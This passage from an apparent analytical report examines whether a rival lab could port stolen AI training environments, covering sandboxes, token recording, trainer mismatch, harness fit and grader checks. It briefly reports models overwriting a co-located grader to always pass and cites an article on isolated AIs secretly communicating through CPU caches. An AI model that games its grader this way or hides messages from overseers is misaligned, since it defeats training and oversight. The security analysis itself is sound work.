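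A rival that steals tasks built from a private repository can run them only if it also has the images or the repository itself, because it can't get the code anywhere else. SemiAnalysis believes that some buyers acquire defunct startups partly to obtain their code for new environments.

### What OpenAI built around its sandboxes

Coding tasks can keep nearly everything they need in an image, but tasks that require the model to search the web can't. OpenAI's recent changes show how much a lab may have to provide for such tasks. On 23 October 2026 the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes an "offline world" for training its most advanced models. The models no longer have live internet access during training, and instead browse and search a large collection of web pages that OpenAI saved and indexed. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of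 Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they also have browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, all isolated from the live internet, and each agent can communicate only with approved agents.

虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, explains that OpenAI's Linux setup puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Firewalls limit the physical servers' connections, and identity rules control who can use which resources. The infrastructure still needs some outside connections for performance metrics, logs and authentication.

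In August OpenAI had already reported that higher security standards for its research environments took "substantial engineering work" and caused great expense and delays. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays a post by an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, who wrote that training uses many different resources and tools and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The number of people adds to the difficulty, because some are likely to use whatever internal services are convenient.

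Only some of this work makes porting harder. The virtual machines and firewalls protect OpenAI's systems and the outside world from the model, and a task can usually run with weaker protection. A coding task from such a setup would probably need little more than its image. The saved copy of the web matters much more, because a question written against one copy may not have the same answer on another. A rival could let its model use the live internet instead, but pages change or disappear, so some questions would become impossible to answer.

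INTELLECT-3's search tasks are much easier to move. The model sends its queries to Serper, a commercial search service, and reads the live pages. A rival that copied those tasks would need only its own Serper account, although the pages would still change over time. Search tasks can therefore depend on a service anyone can buy or on a collection that only one company has.

Going offline may also make some suites easier to copy. When a lab cuts its sandboxes off from the internet, it has to bring every service a task uses inside, as files or programs that someone could copy along with the tasks. Before that, a task might have called a dozen outside services, some of which no longer exist. Whether OpenAI's suites became more portable depends on how its engineers stored the replacements, and there is no public account of that.

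### Do rivals lack only the tasks?

This evidence may mean that a rival with a mature sandbox platform needs only the tasks. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba already run tens or hundreds of thousands of sandboxes. Prime Intellect, a smaller company, ran thousands and wrote code that handles three common formats for software tasks. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic makes its environment vendors follow particular sandbox frameworks in most domains. If so, a thief would have to support only a few sandbox conventions instead of one for each vendor.

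The other view is that the internal services stay behind, so the rival has to rebuild each one or give up the tasks that use it.

I think most repository and programming tasks would run on another training stack, as long as the copy includes the images or the code is public. I think search tasks that use a private collection, and computer-use tasks whose applications run on shared servers, would not run without those resources. The portability of a whole suite therefore depends on its mix of tasks. The most useful number would be how many tasks in a leading lab's suite call internal services, but there is no published count for any of them.

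As with adapters, the amount of rebuilding depends on how many different services the tasks use. If 300 tasks all call one mock shop, a single replacement restores them all, but if each calls its own service, the rival has 300 small rebuilding jobs and would probably skip most of them. Replacing a simple mock is routine work for engineers with AI coding tools. A large saved copy of the web takes much longer to replace, and the result won't match the original.

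A lab can measure this on its own suite by taking a random sample of tasks, starting them in an account with no access to internal systems, and applying each reference solution. Suppose 150 of 200 tasks start and pass, 40 fail because they call the same internal search index, and 10 fail for unrelated reasons. Then about three quarters of the suite would run elsewhere unchanged, and a rival that replaced the index might bring that close to 95%, if its replacement returned the pages the tasks need. A security team can also use the test to find which service protects the most tasks by being hard to copy.

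## Connecting the environments to another lab's sampling and training code

Once the sandbox runs, a lab needs code that lets its model act in it and keeps the exact record of the model's actions that reinforcement learning requires. A rival that already trains agents has this code, and it works with any environment that communicates with the model in a standard way.

### One request, as text and as tokens

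Language models read and write tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The harness works with text instead. In the Django task, it sends the inference server the bug report and the conversation so far and gets back the next command to run.

NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide for people connecting trainers to NeMo Gym, describes how the server turns messages into a reply. The server formats the messages into one string using a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. It converts the string to token IDs, and the model samples new IDs one at a time. The server converts the new IDs back to text, picks out any tool call and returns the result. An agent that takes 50 turns to fix a bug goes through this process 50 times.

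The trainer adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, so it needs their IDs and usually their log-probabilities, not just the text. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it during sampling.

An ordinary chat endpoint, which takes messages and returns text, is enough for evaluation, because the result depends only on what the model's commands did to the code. Prime Intellect considers such an endpoint fine for evaluation and short single-turn training, but warns that it can break a multi-turn rollout into several training samples. A suite connected this way can therefore score a rival's model correctly but train it badly.

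### How the tokens change between turns

A tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, always splits a given string the same way, but a model can generate that string as a different sequence of tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "having", which the model may sample as `h` and `aving` but the tokenizer splits into `hav` and `ing`.

Retokenization drift occurs when a trainer rebuilds a rollout from saved text and gets different tokens from the ones the model sampled. Suppose the model writes "having" in its first turn by sampling `h`, with a probability of 2%, and then `aving`, with a probability of 50%. The harness adds the word to the conversation as text and sends everything back for the second turn. If the trainer later tokenizes the saved text, it gets `hav` and `ing`. When the rollout succeeds, the trainer raises the probability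 of these two tokens, which the model never sampled.

Tool calls and templates can change the text as well as the tokens. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model writes a weather lookup on a single line, and the chat template spreads the same call over several lines at the next turn. *No More Retokenization Drift*, by the developers of Microsoft's training framework Agent Lightning, warns that a parser may repair a malformed tool call, which hides the model's mistake from training. According to Prime Intellect, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 templates also delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns.

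Retokenization alone changes very few tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded rollouts from four models, which changed at most 5.2% of rollouts and 0.08% of tokens. They then split tokens deliberately to see how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 moved a single training update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with a different one. They also compared 18 pairs of full training runs, one on the original tokens and one with a tenth of the tokens split. The run on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. The average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so splitting may have no effect on final accuracy.

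Those rollouts were answers to arithmetic and school mathematics problems, and coding agents are probably more exposed. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases in which software parsed and rewrote a tool call, and the text changed in all nine. In *AT²PO* (2026), which trains search agents, keeping the original tokens removed a major source of instability on a small Qwen model.

### Keeping the original tokens

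The remedy is to record the tokens where the model produces them. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, has been able to return the token IDs of the prompt and response along with the usual text, and a harness can ignore the extra fields. Brown's verifiers library began tracking tokens across turns in version 0.1.8 (November 2025). In *Miles v0.1* (2026), another open training framework, the server saves the token IDs and log-probabilities after each successful turn and overrides any token fields the agent supplies. *Polar* (2026) copies the sampled tokens from the inference server's responses. All these designs keep the record outside the task files, so a rival can use the designs with tasks it didn't write.

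Recording the output is not enough, because the model's earlier output is also part of its next prompt. In the example, the second turn follows a prompt that contains `hav` and `ing`. If the trainer records `h` and `aving` instead, it scores the second turn against a prompt the model never received, as He and colleagues warn. NVIDIA's fix avoids this by inserting the original tokens into the prompt before the model generates its next turn. Developers call the whole arrangement "token-in, token-out".

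A trainer can also start a new training sample whenever the tokens stop matching. This is accurate but can repeat a lot of computation. If an agent takes 50 turns of about 1,000 tokens each and the trainer treats every turn as a separate sample with its full history, it processes about 1.3 million tokens instead of 50,000. Agent Lightning joins consecutive turns when their tokens match and starts a new sample when they don't. In its coding runs, only 36% of rollouts fit in a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.41 samples.

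### When the inference server and the trainer disagree

The inference server and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. They usually run different software, and small rounding differences add up. The server may also hold older weights, because many labs let it keep sampling while the trainer updates the model.

Trainers correct for this with the importance ratio π/μ, where π is the probability the trainer gives a token and μ is the probability the inference server gave it. If the trainer gives a token 10% and the server gave it 8%, the ratio is 1.25, and the trainer counts that token's contribution 1.25 times. For a whole rollout of T tokens, the ratios multiply:

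π(rollout)/μ(rollout) = exp( Σ [log π(token t) − log μ(token t)] ), summed over t = 1 to T

Small differences between the trainer's and the server's log-probabilities can add up over a long rollout. If the trainer's are 0.0005 higher on each of 10,000 tokens, the sum is 5 and the ratio is e⁵ ≈ 148, so that rollout would count as much as 148 ordinary ones. If differences of the same size had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a sum of typically about 0.05 and a ratio within roughly 5% of 1.

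Gaps this small occur even in well-matched systems. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open trainer from NVIDIA, reports an average log-probability gap between 0.00029 and 0.0012 during training of a model with 753 billion parameters. The run lasted only 28 updates, and a check that discards rollouts with too much disagreement removed none.

Most trainers therefore apply the ratio to one token at a time, where a gap of 0.0005 changes almost nothing. But *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps near 1.0 on some tokens, which is a factor of about 2.7. Trainers usually protect against this by capping the ratio or dropping tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a cap that tightens as the model's confidence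 in a token rises. This cap had the best average score of the methods tested on each of three mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones they use.

A mismatch between the inference engine's probabilities and the trainer's can ruin a training run. The *Diagnosing* paper compared vLLM with an inference engine whose probabilities matched the trainer's exactly. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while the matched run reached 0.534. Both runs left out the usual corrections, and the paper found that a combination of existing ones came close to the matched run. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that ratio corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse.

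Outdated sampler weights are harder to correct for than low precision. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. With an up-to-date sampler, the model reached 46.5% accuracy. With capped importance ratios as the correction, it reached 43.2% when the sampler ran at low precision and 20.9% when the sampler kept its starting weights throughout.

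The ratio can't correct for retokenization. If the trainer gives `hav` 0.1% and `ing` 90%, dividing these by the recorded probabilities of `h` and `aving` gives 0.05 and 1.8, which are meaningless because they compare different tokens. Agent Lightning's developers make the same point, and Dong and Qin proved for a simplified model that reweighting an update cannot, in general, make two ways of splitting the text agree.

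These problems all depend on the rival's model, hardware and software, so they would affect its own environments as much as stolen ones. A lab that trains agents successfully has already controlled these problems. The main risk is a suite with much longer tasks than the rival is used to, because small gaps can accumulate further over long rollouts and the sampler's weights have more time to go out of date.

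### What changes in a trainer's configuration

NVIDIA's guide *Training with VeRL* describes a short connection between NeMo Gym's environments and verl, an open-source trainer that NVIDIA didn't develop.

| What changes | How much |
|---|---|
| Launch script | Four lines: two for the data loader, one for the code that runs rollouts, one for the path to a settings file |
| Settings file | One short file listing the servers to start |
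| Training data | One field per row, naming the agent that handles it |
| Installation | A particular container image and version of verl |

None of the four lines changes the model, the loss or the optimiser. A user adds a second environment by listing its configuration in the settings file and mixing its rows into the data. NVIDIA's example trains on an office-assistant environment and a set of mathematics problems in the same run. Some environments that launch their own containers need further setup.

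The table leaves out the work of writing the code that the four lines load. NVIDIA's *Integration Footprint* lists five components for connecting a new trainer: a chat-style server in front of the model, the token fix, code that starts NeMo Gym, code that coordinates rollouts, and a link to the training loop. None is specific to one environment, so a rival with an unsupported trainer would build them once. After that, each environment in NeMo Gym's format would need only its configuration and data.

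Versions have to match as well. NVIDIA's *RL Framework Compatibility* pairs each listed NeMo Gym release with one release of NVIDIA's own trainer, and lists support for another trainer, Unsloth, only in the version NVIDIA tested. A rival can fix a mismatch by installing the right version.

### Two open trainers compared

MOLT and Prime Intellect's *PRIME-RL* come from different companies, but both sample with vLLM and train with FSDP2, a PyTorch tool that spreads a model across GPUs. They differ more in how they connect to an environment.

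| | prime-rl | MOLT |
|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Environments in verifiers' format | Programs that call a model through an OpenAI or Anthropic client; also gym-style classes |
| Where it records tokens | In verifiers' server between harness and model | In a "capture server" between agent and model |
| If the agent rewrites its history | Each branch becomes a training sample | A new segment begins, with the same reward |
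| Scale its developers claim | More than 1,000 GPUs | A 753-billion-parameter model on 256 training GPUs |

For a suite already in verifiers' format, prime-rl is the easier choice. MOLT suits a suite built around a complete agent program. In Hu and colleagues' example, the agent's code doesn't handle tokens or log-probabilities. It gets the model's address from the trainer, performs its task and returns a reward.

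MOLT is also small. Its developers count about 9,200 lines of Python in its reinforcement learning code, compared with about 25,000 in slime, another open trainer, and 62,000 in verl. An engineer or an AI coding tool can read all of it, which would help a rival whose stolen suite needed an unusual change to the trainer. The small size doesn't seem to make it unreliable. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained on it for 1,464 updates raised its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 46% to 66%.

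Public tools therefore cover most of what this check requires. Verifiers environments also work with at least three trainers besides prime-rl, according to Prime Intellect. A rival that had never trained an agent could start with one of these trainers, although running it well at scale would still take experience and a lot of computing power.

### Suites that call the owner's sampler directly

A rival has more work to do if the environment's own code uses the lab's private sampling software. A lab might have good reasons to write it that way, and the amount of work depends on the reason.

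**Branching rollouts.** Some training methods, such as AT²PO, save an attempt partway through and try several continuations. The environment's code may then control where the sampler branches, and the trainer has to divide the reward among the turns. The public library Verifiers has supported branching since version 0.1.8, so a rival could rewrite the branching code to use it. Dividing the reward is part of the owner's training method, which a thief who copied only the environments wouldn't have.

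**Custom context handling.** Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the harness summarises earlier turns or hands part of the work to a second agent. Either can split one rollout into several training samples, and trainers differ in how they count them. He et al. show that if one rollout succeeds and produces three samples, while another fails and produces one, the average reward is 1/2 when the trainer counts rollouts and 3/4 when it counts samples. Counting samples therefore reduces the credit for the success (its reward minus the average) from 0.5 to 0.25, before any rescaling.

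Whether a stack counts by rollout or by sample affects results. In He and colleagues' coding runs, counting by rollout throughout reached 38.2% on validation tasks, compared with 35.0% when counting by sample. Counting by rollout only in the credit calculation, and not when averaging the loss, gave 33.1%. The differences are a few points on one model, but they show that the same environment can train a model differently in two stacks that both run it correctly. NVIDIA describes training on rewritten histories as an open research question.

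**Internal token formats.** An environment may store its prompts as token IDs or check the model's output for particular IDs. The same IDs would stand for different text in a rival's vocabulary. If the thief also copied the tokenizer, an engineer can convert the prompts back to text and rewrite the checks. Without the tokenizer, the stored prompts and any saved rollouts are close to useless. A rival with the tokenizer could train its model to imitate the rollouts' text, but their log-probabilities describe the original lab's model.

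Nobody has published how many in-house environments work in any of these ways. Vendors' products probably rarely do, since they are built for resale. An in-house team, however, may use the internal sampler because it is convenient or fast.

As with adapters, the amount of work also depends on whether all environments reach the sampler through one shared client or each team wrote its own calls. A lab may be able to tell from its own records whether this work is needed at all. If it has ever tested the suite on another company's model through a public API, the tasks run without its private sampler.

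## Judging whether the tasks suit another lab's model and agent harness

Even if a ported task runs and comes with an exact token record, the rival's model learns from it only if some attempts score better than others. That depends on how hard the task is for the rival's model in the rival's harness, but the suite's owner chose the tasks using its own model and harness.

### Six attempts at the same task

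Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used training method, scores attempts with the formula for Â. Suppose the rival's model tries the Django bug six times:

| Successes | Average reward | Â for each success | Â for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.33 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 | none |

The model learns only from the group with two successes. Six failures can also mean the port is broken, which the grader checks should reveal.

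For six attempts at a pass rate of p, the earlier formula gives the chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, as 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶.

### A weaker or stronger model

The 2–3% floor on pass rates from Barber and Denain's interviews is stricter than the 70% ceiling. At a 2% pass rate, only 11% of groups of six attempts contain both passes and failures. At 70% the figure is 88%, the same as at 30%. A lab that drops a task at 70% could still get plenty of signal from it, and probably drops it because it expects to learn more from a harder one. A rival could keep training on the dropped task.

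The lower limit also depends on how many attempts a lab can run per task. At a 1% pass rate, a group of six attempts contains at least one success about 6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. A rival with more compute can therefore use harder tasks, though the compute spent on a task can already cost more than the task itself did.

A different model shifts all of these rates. Suppose a weaker rival's model has one fifth of the owner's odds of solving each task (the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and a stronger rival's model has five times the owner's odds. The table gives each pass rate, with the share of mixed groups of six in brackets:

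| Owner's model | Weaker rival's model | Stronger rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (26%) | 1% (6%) | 21% (75%) |
| 30% (88%) | 8% (39%) | 68% (90%) |
| 70% (88%) | 32% (90%) | 92% (39%) |

A weaker rival learns most from the tasks that the owner is about to retire. If a lab stores its retired tasks with its current ones, the old tasks may be more useful to such a rival than the new ones. A stronger rival learns most from the owner's hardest tasks, because the easier ones no longer teach it much.

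A suite with a wide range of difficulty transfers better than one tuned narrowly to the owner's model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. A rival's weaker model could progress the same way from a lower starting point, as long as the suite has enough tasks at each level. Owners have their own reasons to want such a range, so many suites probably have one.

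*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a task set suits a model it wasn't built for. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers kept only the tasks that their small model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. That left 96 of 209 tasks (46%) in one benchmark and 114 of 192 (59%) in another. They kept a task if the results were mixed under at least one of three harnesses, so the share under a single harness was probably lower. They had also already trained the model on solved examples from the same benchmarks, which changed its pass rates.

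An owner can run a similar test on its own suite with an outside model, such as a strong open-weight one. For example, the model might attempt each of 200 sampled tasks eight times, with mixed results on 80 tasks, only failures on 90 and only passes on 30. About 40% of the suite would then be immediately useful for training that model. More attempts would move some of the 90 failed tasks into the usable group, because a model with a 2% pass rate on a task fails eight times in a row about 85% of the time.

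### Why the harness matters to the model

In the Django task, the owner's harness might have an editing tool that takes line numbers, while the rival's model was trained to edit by giving the old text and its replacement. The model could find the right fix, `\Z`, and still fail because the tool rejects its edits.

In a June 2026 post about OpenEnv, Hugging Face claimed that frontier labs train their models and harnesses together, so the two fit "like hand in glove". It gave this as one reason agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep improving, but conceded that models can work in other harnesses "to some extent". The post cites no evidence from the labs, and OpenEnv's backers have a reason to stress the close fit because they want to give open-source developers the same advantage.

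*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, warns that training in a single harness may tie the model's strategies to that harness. Xiaomi's engineers considered training in several production harnesses but decided against it, because these surround the model with safeguards, fixed workflows and extra instructions, and an engineer can't easily change one part without affecting the others. Instead, they built small harnesses from a common minimal loop and varied the parts. A suite whose tasks already run in several harnesses, as Xiaomi's would, should be easier for a rival to use.

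### One set of tasks, several harnesses

Lee and colleagues' experiments come close to the rival's situation because the researchers changed the harness but kept each task's container and grader fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and repeated parts of the work with Google's Gemma-3-4B. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the solved examples.

The team used four benchmarks. In MedAgentBench, the model looks up and enters information in a simulated medical records system, and in AppWorld it operates simulated apps. Reasoning Gym generates puzzles, and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether the model calls the right functions. For each benchmark, the team trained with three harnesses and held back a fourth for testing. Some harnesses were complete agents, such as Terminus-2, which works through a terminal. Others differed mainly in the format of the model's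 actions, such as native tool calls, JSON objects or XML tags.

The harness made a large difference before training. On MedAgentBench, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded 4% of the time through Terminus-2, 24% through native tool calls, 36% through the benchmark's own harness and about 49% through the XML harness that the team had held back. Six attempts at a task with a 4% pass rate include both successes and failures about a fifth of the time, compared with more than nine times in ten at a 36% pass rate. Changing the harness can therefore move a task into or out of the useful range without any change to the model.

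Even with its best harness, each model missed some tasks that it solved with another. Qwen3-4B solved 46 MedAgentBench tasks in at least one of four attempts through the three training harnesses, but missed eight of them with its best harness. Qwen3-32B depended less on the harness on this benchmark, missing three of 53. But a larger model doesn't necessarily make the harness unimportant, since on AppWorld Qwen3-32B solved 89 tasks in total and only 49 with its best harness.

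#### Teaching the task and the harness separately

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a model can learn a task through one harness and apply what it learned through another. They trained the model by distillation, which teaches it to imitate another model's successful attempts. They also tried what they call harness rehearsal, in which the instructions spell out each step and the model only has to carry them out in the target harness. This way, the model practises using the harness but is taught almost nothing about how to solve the task.

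For BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the target harness used native tool calls:

| Training given to Qwen3-4B | Success in the first run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | not applicable |
| Solved tasks from the other two harnesses | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| Rehearsal in the target harness | 32.5% | 31.1% |
| Both | 58.8% | 56.8% |

Training on solved tasks alone and rehearsal alone each left the model worse than no training. In the lowest-scoring runs after training on solved tasks, about 40% of the model's turns contained a tool call written as text in another harness's format, which the target harness didn't carry out. After rehearsal, these calls almost disappeared and the model could use what it had learned from the solved tasks. Combining the two did about as well as training directly on solved tasks in the target harness, which scored 55.2% in the first run.

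The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks. On MedAgentBench with Terminus-2 as the target, solved tasks alone gave 2.0%, rehearsal alone 9.5%, and both together 34.4%. The gain extended to types of task that the rehearsals did not cover, so the model probably had not just memorised answers.

These results suggest that stolen tasks would be more useful to a rival than any recorded rollouts that come with them. Task knowledge carried over to another harness after modest practice, which for BFCL was 268 rehearsal attempts. In another test, 186 attempts raised success through an unfamiliar XML harness from 19.9% to 36.6% and barely changed success through the others. But a rival that trained its model to imitate stolen rollouts from the owner's harness could make the model worse at working in the rival's own harness. Distilling Qwen3-4B on native tool calls alone cut its success through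 the JSON harness from 33.5% to 0.1%.

#### Reinforcement learning did less damage

Lee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in one harness didn't cause this kind of collapse. Starting from the untrained model, they ran GRPO on MedAgentBench using only the benchmark's own harness. Success in that harness rose from 36.1% to 59.8%. Success stayed at 5.0% in Terminus-2, went from 24.3% to 25.1% with native tool calls, and rose from 50.1% to 57.2% in the held-back XML harness.

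So the rival's model could train in the owner's harness without losing its ability to use its own, but much of the gain might not carry over to its own harness. Training in several harnesses worked better. After distillation on examples from all three training harnesses, GRPO through all three raised native tool calls from 56.4% to 85.7%, compared with 61.4% for GRPO through the benchmark's own harness alone.

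These results may not hold for a frontier model or a long training run. Qwen3-4B is tiny by a leading lab's standards, and each MedAgentBench run had only 12 updates at a tenth of the learning rate used for distillation. So few updates at such a low learning rate would probably do less harm under any method. The distillation also trained the model to predict the harness's own messages, whereas GRPO adjusted only the tokens the model wrote. The team tested one held-out harness per benchmark and left out tasks that need tools only some harnesses have.

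A study of coding agents was less encouraging about gains carrying over. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on rollouts from four open harnesses and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on how they grouped the rewards, training raised the average success rate by 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points over the same model after supervised fine-tuning, too little to rule out chance. Success varied much more between harnesses, from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands, averaged over all versions of the model. There was no significant gain in a fifth harness that the model hadn't trained in. With so few successes, the model may have been too weak for the tasks, so the experiment is a better test of what happens when tasks are too hard for a model than of whether gains transfer between harnesses.

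When a rival runs the same task in several harnesses, it matters how the trainer groups attempts for comparison. If every attempt in harness A succeeds and every attempt in harness B fails, comparing attempts only within each harness gives no signal. Pooling them reinforces the attempts made in A, but may teach the model to use A's tools rather than do the task. Le and colleagues found that pooling gave more attempts a nonzero estimated advantage (Â) but did not consistently perform better in the new harness.

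Newer training methods are designed to transfer better between harnesses. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with *Harness-S* (2026) still outperformed models trained in other ways when tested in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two other agent harnesses, though it scored lower in both than in its training harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training across many harness configurations improved skills such as following the interface's rules and recovering from errors, compared with training in one.

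### What the Harbor evaluation can settle

Shi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about finished models. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks, each model in Terminus-2 and in its own company's harness. They estimated how much the model and the harness each added to a score between 0 and 1. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.451, which was 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness.

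This suggests that a rival with a strong model could lose a few points by changing harness but keep most of the suite's value. But the eight models range from small, cheap ones to the companies' best, which widens the model range. The estimated gap between two of the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.056, less than the harness range. For two labs with models of similar strength, the harness could matter as much as the model.

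The estimate also can't show whether a harness suits one model better than another, which a rival needs to know. Shi and colleagues calculate a single value for each harness and apply it to every model, and they never ran a GPT model in Claude Code or a Claude model in Codex.

A second test in the same work did run other companies' models in Claude Code. On 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did better in Terminus-2, passing 8.5% compared with 6.1% in Claude Code. One would expect this pattern if the American labs train their models for their own harnesses. But each configuration had only one attempt per task, so Kimi's difference amounts to two tasks. Terminus-2 also lacks the image and web tools in the companies' harnesses, which would lower the score of even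 a model that had never trained in any of those harnesses.

Even a precise evaluation would not show whether the tasks would work for training. An average loss of nine points may matter little for a task the model solves 50% of the time, but could make a task it solves 5% of the time useless for training. Training also changes the model, and can improve its performance in one harness while harming it in another, as happened in Lee and colleagues' distillation runs. The most useful evidence would come from training a large model on the same tasks in two harnesses and testing it in both, but no frontier lab has published such a comparison.

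### Using the tasks to make training examples

As a fallback, the rival can use the suite to produce data for supervised fine-tuning, a method that trailing labs tend to prefer anyway. A capable model attempts the tasks, the graders pick out the successful attempts, and the rival trains its own model to imitate them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it was easy to add examples to the training mix, and another interviewee said that demand had grown especially for examples of tool use.

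Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts tolerates a wider range of task difficulty than GRPO. A task that the model passes every time gives GRPO no signal but still yields a good example for fine-tuning. A task with a 1% pass rate yields one after about 100 attempts on average. One interviewee thought supervised fine-tuning was most practical when good attempts are easy to produce but it is hard to get reliable graders or attempts that differ enough in score.

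A small amount of training data can improve a model's success in a harness. For AppWorld, Lee and colleagues collected 208 successful attempts at 60 of the 94 training tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on them raised its success rate in the benchmark's code harness from 4.2% to 19.5%, and each run used a single H100 GPU. A frontier-sized model would need far more hardware and probably more examples.

This use can't improve a model as much as reinforcement learning can. A task that no available model can solve produces no examples, so the rival gets least from the hardest tasks. A reference solution only partly makes up for this, because the corrected Django file doesn't show how an agent would find and test the fix. The graders still have to work, or the rival will train its model to imitate failures.

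Supervised fine-tuning can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning on tasks that were too hard for it. On MedAgentBench in the Terminus-2 harness, Qwen3-4B scored 5.0% at first, 27.3% after training on solved examples from three harnesses, and 53.1% after GRPO in Terminus-2. At a 5% success rate, about a quarter of groups of six attempts include both successes and failures, compared with about 85% at 27%. A trailing lab with access to a stronger model could therefore make part of a suite learnable for its own model. Strong open-weight models make this more likely, though the examples have to come from a harness close enough to the one the lab uses.

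## Testing whether the graders still give the same rewards

Each attempt at the ported Django task gets a reward of 0 or 1, but you can't tell from the reward alone whether the owner's system would have given the same one. A sandbox timeout or a newer library can turn a correct fix into a 0, and porting can change rewards in several other ways that are just as hard to notice.

| Change in the port | What happens to the reward |
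|---|---|
| Lower memory or CPU limit | The container fails during a correct attempt, which earns 0 |
| Higher limit | Approaches that failed in the owner's sandbox succeed |
| Shorter timeout, or a slower inference server | An unfinished attempt earns 0 |
| Newer library | A test fails whatever the model does |
| Missing simulated event | The model can't finish the task, and every attempt earns 0 |
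| Grader within the model's reach | The model can earn 1 without solving the task |
| Different judge model | Some attempts gain a reward and others lose one |

It is especially hard to notice that the model can access the grader, because the scores look plausible. Shi and colleagues warn that if the model and the grader share a container, the model can overwrite the judge's files to always return a pass. Running the reference solution doesn't expose this, because it usually bypasses the judge.

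### Time, memory and processor limits

Even an experienced lab can get scores that differ from the official ones on a benchmark whose files are all public. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

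The two systems applied the same resource figures differently. A container platform can reserve some memory for a container and set a separate limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used each task's recommended figure for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same:

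| Resources | Container errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended figure, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the figure | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended figure mostly prevented errors in attempts that would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4, so the model was solving tasks it couldn't solve before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large data-science libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A rival that sets tighter limits than the owner would therefore reward different strategies on the same tasks.

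The effect was smaller on repository tasks like the Django bug. When Anthropic gave 227 SWE-bench problems five times as much memory, with ten attempts at each, the score rose by 1.54 points.

Average memory use is a poor guide for setting a sandbox's memory limit. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the resources that coding agents consume, reports that memory use can change by up to 2.9 GB within one second, and that 98.5% of memory bursts come during tool calls such as running tests or installing packages. A rival that packs sandboxes tightly to save hardware would kill some of them during these bursts.

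The owner of an environment may not have enforced the resource limits written in its task files. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage several workloads at once, each container has a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but the platform doesn't enforce it and measured use sometimes exceeds it. A port that enforced the written limit would be stricter than the original. The prompt also lists the model's allocation as four CPU cores and 8 GB, so anyone who changes the allocation has to change the prompt too, or the model will plan with the wrong figures.

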